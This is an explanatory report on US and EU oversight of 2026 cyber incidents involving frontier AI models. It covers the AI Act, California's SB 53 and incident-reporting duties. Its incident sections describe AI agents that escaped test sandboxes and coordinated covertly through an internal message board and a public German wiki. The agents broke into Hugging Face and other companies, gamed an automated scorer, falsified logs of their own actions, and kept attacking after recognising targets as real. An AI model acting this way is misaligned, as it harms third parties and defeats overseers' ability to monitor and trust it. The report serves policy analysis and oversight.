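# How the United States and the European Union oversee cyber incidents caused by frontier AI models

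## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States and the European Union

In 2026, AI models being tested at two Californian companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into other organisations' computer systems, and authorities in both the United States and the European Union responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). By then the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had sent both companies formal requests for information. It was still assessing their replies in early December, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

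The EU has a single regulation on AI. It binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and one office in Brussels enforces it against the makers of those models. The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. Oversight there falls to state legislatures and attorneys general, Congress, several federal agencies and the courts, and some of the relevant laws long predate the technology.

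### Frontier models, agents and cyber evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, reason and use software across many subjects, whereas a narrower system might only read X-rays. Because models keep improving, one that was at the frontier last year may be well behind it now. Legislators in the European Union and California wanted a firmer test, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Compute only approximates ability, but a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

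An AI agent is a model with tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint against OpenAI describes agents as software that uses AI models and tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction. An agent may run programs, open web pages and log in to accounts over many steps, and a company can run hundreds of them at once.

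In an internal cyber evaluation, a developer tests how well its own model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, often before release. The developer gives the model a practice target inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Developers need to know what a model can do to choose the right safeguards, and EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. But the tester has to ask the model to attack something, and if the isolation fails, as it did in the 2026 incidents, the attack can reach someone else's computers.

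### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its rules for frontier AI apply to the "provider", the EU term for the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it and must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models.

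Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model depends largely on the phrase "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an application. The Commission also reads the phrase to include internal uses that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A cyber evaluation of an unreleased model does not fit easily into either category of internal use. Using the same model to run part of a company's public service would come closer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

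The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so OpenAI does not answer to 27 national regulators for its models. Under the Act, national authorities mostly oversee AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes who enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices. The AI Office enforces them where one company makes both the system and the underlying model, and where a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities enforce them for most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for systems that EU institutions use. A national authority that needs a model's technical documentation can ask the AI Office to request it.

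Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The Commission lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider may use its own method instead, but must persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

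The Act's meaning is still unsettled, even though enforcement is centralized. The Commission's guidelines for model providers are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The United States

Congress has discussed frontier AI at length but has not passed a general law on it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by 17 September none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

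Federal agencies therefore have either general powers over AI companies or no direct power over them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was reportedly stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers in the autumn, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. OpenAI and other companies have promised the White House stronger internal oversight and independent auditing, but under a non-binding framework.

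Binding rules made for frontier models come from the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, addresses the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Companies that make the models, which the law calls "developers", report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also have frontier-model laws, and they use California's term "critical safety incident" for the events that a developer must report.

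State attorneys general can also sue under laws older than these statutes. Bonta's suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a "public nuisance", meaning interference with rights shared by a community. The suit followed a formal investigation and a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced on 1 October in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Boone noted that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot. A single developer may therefore face separate suits from many states at once.

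Bonta has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything. In the EU, the Commission can itself find that a provider broke the AI Act and fine it up to 3% of yearly sales. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. It then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the extra duties apply. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must update the threshold when better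 algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer. It must then also publish and follow a safety framework, and send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Article 51, which sets the EU threshold, has no revenue test.

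The EU and California would treat a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations by a company with two billion dollars of revenue differently. That is three times the EU's compute threshold for extra duties. If the company intends to offer the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, but if the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the company. In California, the same model is at 30% of the compute threshold in SB 53, so it is not a frontier model, regardless of the company's revenue. If the company has also trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer, SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents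 involving the smaller model.

Further training could make the model a frontier model under California law too. California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the company used another 8 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would come to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would qualify.

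Although the AI Act has a lower compute threshold, SB 53 applies more clearly to models that have not been released. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it in the laboratory. SB 53 covers the model even if it never goes on sale, because the law applies to anyone who has begun to train a frontier model and expressly addresses internal use. Under the AI Act, the developer may have to notify the Commission of a model it intends for the EU market, but how far the other duties apply before release is open to dispute. This difference is more pressing than the tenfold gap between the compute thresholds because the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

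### The model's maker and the organisation under attack

After an incident of this kind, the company that made the model and the organisation whose systems the intruder entered may both have legal duties, under separate bodies of law. The AI Act and SB 53 cover the model's developer, including what the model did, how the company had assessed the risk and what it will change. Data-protection and cybersecurity laws apply to the organisation that was broken into and mainly concern whose data or services were affected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires the organisation that controls personal data to notify the authorities of a breach, whoever or whatever caused it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. American states have their own breach-notification laws.

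In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reported. Whether Hugging Face had to notify anyone would depend largely on whether the datasets held personal information, not on the size of OpenAI's model. The models also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so OpenAI was both their developer and the operator of a breached system.

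The victim usually has its own access logs but may not realise that the intruder was an AI model, while the developer has the record of what the model was told to do and what it did. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by letting any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review the others. The EU's AI Office has a complaint tool for companies and individuals, but it is meant for alleged breaches of the AI Act by providers of AI systems under the Office's supervision, and victims are not required to use it.

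### When the laws took effect

SB 53 and the EU's duties for model providers are both recent, and the EU set enforcement to begin a year after those duties took effect.

| Date | Law | What began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act | The Act entered into force, with most duties to follow later |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | The state's duties for frontier developers began to apply |
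| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission gained its powers to enforce the duties of model providers, including by fines |

In the year before its powers began in August 2026, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code of Practice, and it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

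When the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for half a year. The EU duties also applied, if they cover models in testing, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

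## The 2026 incidents: what happened and who was affected

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face published accounts of the intrusions that came to light in July, and outside researchers examined part of what happened at OpenAI. The main evidence for the wiki incident comes from outsiders who found the agents' posts online. OpenAI has confirmed that incident but explained little of it.

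### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account. An autonomous AI agent system had spent a weekend inside part of the company's production infrastructure, the computers that run its service. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys that open other systems). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It later found that the intruder had reached customers' data in five datasets.

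Hugging Face did not yet know whose model it was dealing with. Its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, and when staff tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. Staff switched to a model they could download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own role.

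OpenAI gave its account of the events in a technical report of 26 August. It first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

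The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They escaped their sandbox through flaws in a software service on OpenAI's network. They then got into Hugging Face by exploiting flaws in its systems and using credentials that its users had left exposed online.

The incidents involved two OpenAI models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to customers. OpenAI first called the prototype a "pre-release model", which suggested that it was a forthcoming product, but clarified on 28 July that it had never meant to release it. The prototype did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins on another server and copied private data into a public dataset. Both models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of their capabilities.

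By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers between 11 and 13 July. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent drafted a change to the company's source code, but the change never reached the live service.

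In its July update, OpenAI said that the agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They only read data in two of the accounts and used the other two to store data or relay traffic. The August report described an account on an unnamed storage service, where agents kept data and tools, and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. The agents took over the application and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI found no wider effect on the storage service, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

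On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other internal systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. It began shutting down the test that day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen before July

The agents' behaviour had developed over two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not finish its task offline tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note on an internal service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet.

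OpenAI reported that an internal team noticed an agent using the message board at about that time, along with instances of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents on unrelated work used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create material on that platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were already acting through other people's accounts at Hugging Face more than six weeks before it.

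The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

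OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This suggests a failure to pass information on, because one team had seen the behaviour in May and on-call responders had seen it in June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

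### The outside review

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out three weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

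The three investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that they did it to obtain the test's solutions. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their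 results.

METR found that some agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that they had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale, but it matters to anyone investigating such an incident because these transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did.

OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts that the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The review excluded the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, though they said the tools were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public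 information from the published text. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Critics thought the arrangement was too weak. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Another researcher, Peter Wildeford, said OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. METR's review is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. The investigators had no remit to ask what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so the review provides no evidence about that.

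### The Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July its staff began reviewing records of 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day they had found six in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had broken into the systems of a total of three outside organisations. The dates and details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

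The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that carries out cyber evaluations for AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environments had internet access. Anthropic had told Claude that it was offline, and Claude attacked real systems while looking for its practice targets.

The most serious intrusion, in Anthropic's view, involved the model Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data.

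Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these events happened in April, about three months or more before Anthropic noticed. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and wrote to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

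Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. The models had been instructed to attack something and had false information about where they were. This explains why each intrusion started, but only partly why it continued. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Only the internal research model stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this.

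Anthropic was in talks with METR about an outside review when it published its count of three cases in which a model entered third-party systems without authorisation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the count proved incomplete when the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

### The wiki incident

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents with limited web access discovered that they could write on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it to exchange answers to their tasks and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

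The agents first posted there on 24 May, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), which is based on the researchers' report. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and created backup copies when the moderator deleted pages. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

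Published totals vary. Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts. The common figure of about 18,000 seems to include some posts on other sites, since The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* places them "principally" on DseWiki. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had been training the agents or evaluating them.

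The researchers, who included the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. Their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day.

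Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Others said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known or when.

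The wiki's records suggest that OpenAI may have known about the agents' posts earlier. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had seen the posts and shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company probably knew by early July. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the researchers found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that these amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed.

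Other sites besides DseWiki may have been involved. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but had not linked most of the new ones to any company. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had edited one of them, a high school teacher's chemistry site, nearly 30 times. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

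### Other incidents that came to light

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents that outside testers had caused with its models. The first took place at Irregular and closely resembled Anthropic's most serious case. A test environment had internet access by mistake, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. It also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July and found no effect beyond the site's own data.

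The second incident involved the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had given the agents internet access to make a test more realistic. The test began on 25 July. Three days later the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside internet services and reused an access credential that another agent had left in public. It also made attack material reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August.

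After the wiki incident, OpenAI adopted a voluntary policy for disclosing such behaviour. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports on its models' behaviour over the previous six months. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure counts events under investigation, so it does not show how many outside organisations were harmed.

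### Dates and damage compared

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to victim | Public disclosure | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | Agents' code on 41 servers; credentials, private data and four code repositories taken |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one of three not reached by 30 July | 30 July | Credentials taken; several hundred database rows accessed; harmful code on 15 systems; one application compromised |
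| German wiki | 24 May–2 July | Moderator: 2 June; researchers: late August; OpenAI: date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Researchers and Reuters: 4 September; OpenAI: 5 September | Thousands of unwanted posts; no measurable harm shown |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Not disclosed | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Date not disclosed | 4 August | One website exploited |
| OpenAI model in UK AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | Not disclosed | 4 August | None found |

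In every case where the setting is known, the models were being tested, not working for customers. The wiki agents were in either training or testing. The outsiders whose systems they used were not involved in the work, and most had no way of knowing that an AI developer was responsible. Hugging Face had logs, forensic specialists and a model of its own to analyse the attack, but still needed OpenAI to tell it where the agents came from. DseWiki's moderator noticed the posts within nine days, but the public did not learn who was behind them until three months later.

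OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to tell the public, although OpenAI spoke about two of the incidents only after Hugging Face and Reuters had published on them. Anthropic searched for its incidents and disclosed them within a week of finding them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident a day after making the connection, but it confirmed the wiki incident only after others had exposed it. Whether the law also required either company to report to an authority is a separate question.

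The cases also differ in whether the models had been released, which bears on whether the AI Act applies. An unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, with some help from a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the OpenAI model in the UK test. An internal research model caused one of Anthropic's first three cases. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the agents on the wiki ran on a released model.

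The harm also varied widely. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials across its systems. Anthropic's models accessed one company's live data and took another's credentials. On the German wiki, the known harm was the time a moderator spent deleting pages.

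## When an incident must be reported under EU law

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The clause sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report should contain. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and the voluntary Code of Practice covers deadlines and the contents of reports.

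The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not the August 2026 start of enforcement against model providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What counts as a serious incident

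Article 3(49) treats an incident or malfunction as serious if an AI system was at fault or involved and at least one of these results followed, "directly or indirectly":

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

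An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm, so a provider whose agent escapes its sandbox but harms nobody has no serious incident to report. The words "directly or indirectly" extend the definition to harm that arrives through several steps, such as when a model steals a password that a criminal later uses to shut down a water plant.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised them for this. A provider cannot easily tell how much damage to property is "serious", or whether copying a private dataset counts as damage to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) helps only indirectly, because it concerns a parallel duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Reports under that duty are meant to give national market surveillance authorities early warning of harmful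 patterns.

The definition also refers to an AI "system", while Article 55 is about models. This probably makes little difference to the 2026 incidents, because an agent is a model combined with tools, which fits the ordinary idea of a system. The agent does not have to malfunction either. Anthropic's models were following an instruction to attack but attacked the wrong targets, and the word "incident" is broad enough to cover that.

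### Deadlines and contents

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets four deadlines for a first report. Which one applies depends on the kind of harm the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Initial report due | Named in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
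| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The deadlines also apply when the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

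An initial report covers seven items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that documents the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or will do in response
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do

The provider can later add a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It can also later add any pattern connected to the incident that it has found while monitoring the model after release. A provider that lacks some of this information must record the gap in its report.

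Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit the final report, with all nine items, within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

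The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal wrote in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since the Code requires all three. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

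OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. For a provider that has not signed, the only stated deadline is "without undue delay". The Commission could reasonably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark for such a provider, but it would have to justify doing so.

### Breaches that cause no listed harm

The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Article 3(49) does not mention breaches. This difference matters because all of the 2026 incidents were breaches or close to it.

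The safer reading of the Code is that its five-day deadline applies only to serious breaches that also lead to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary provides that the Act's definition prevails where the Act defines a term, and a voluntary code could hardly enlarge a legal duty. The Code can also be read to treat every serious breach as a serious incident. The five-day deadline is hard to explain otherwise, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

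Whether a provider must report that its model has broken into another company's systems therefore depends on what the break-in led to. Many intrusions will meet the definition, because damage to computers may be serious harm to property, and exposing personal data may infringe the EU's data-protection rules, which protect a right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The difficult cases are intrusions in which a model reads or copies business secrets but damages nothing and accesses no personal data. A provider that did not report one could reasonably argue that it had broken neither the Act nor the Code.

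### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

The intrusion into Hugging Face probably meets the definition, although the public evidence leaves some doubt. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which looks like harm to property. If the customer datasets that the agents reached held personal data, the intrusion may also have infringed fundamental-rights obligations. The two-day deadline is the least likely to apply, because it requires an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI would then have five days to report the incident if it was a serious breach, or 15 if OpenAI classed it only as harm to property or rights.

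OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the five-day deadline was 25 July. If the alert on 19 July already gave OpenAI grounds for reasonable suspicion, the deadline was 24 July. Under the 15-day rule, counted from 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August.

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission well before any of these dates. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it of their incidents before they became public. Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its role, so the official presumably meant before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic's staff found the intrusions on 23 and 24 July, which puts a five-day deadline on 28 or 29 July. Anthropic went public on 30 July, so it could have told the Commission before then and still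 have missed the deadline.

Telling the Commission about an incident is also different from filing a report with the seven items. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews, in October, described the companies' documents as voluntary disclosures that the AI Office had found insufficient.

If OpenAI had filed its initial report on 25 July, updates would have been due by 22 August and 19 September. The due date of the final report depends on when the incident was resolved, and the provider is the first to judge that. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The final report was due on 23 September if that resolved the incident, or on 25 October if the incident was resolved only with the technical report of 26 August.

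The facts changed enough over those weeks to justify reporting in stages. METR's August findings contradicted OpenAI's July explanation of why the agents broke in, so a root cause analysis written in July would have been wrong on this point. OpenAI also called its prototype a "pre-release model" until it corrected the description on 28 July, three days after the five-day deadline. The correction matters legally because the Act may treat a model on its way to the market differently from one that its developer never intends to sell.

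OpenAI may also have had an earlier reporting deadline. In the first days of July, its responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service on the company's own network. The Code does not limit cybersecurity breaches to other people's systems. If this breach was serious, and if the damage to OpenAI's own service counted as serious harm to property, a report would have been due around 9 July, two days before the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Both conditions are doubtful. OpenAI repaired the service, and a company can easily regard a compromise of this kind as a fault to fix rather than a serious incident.

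### Whether the duty covers internal models

All of this assumes that Article 55 applies to the models involved. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model, and its developer could argue from the Act's definitions that no duty arose. Zhang Ying sets out this argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. To be a provider, a company must place a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU. A company that only tests a model would then be neither a provider nor the developer of a regulated model. Zhang thinks the drafters had a finished, static model in mind.

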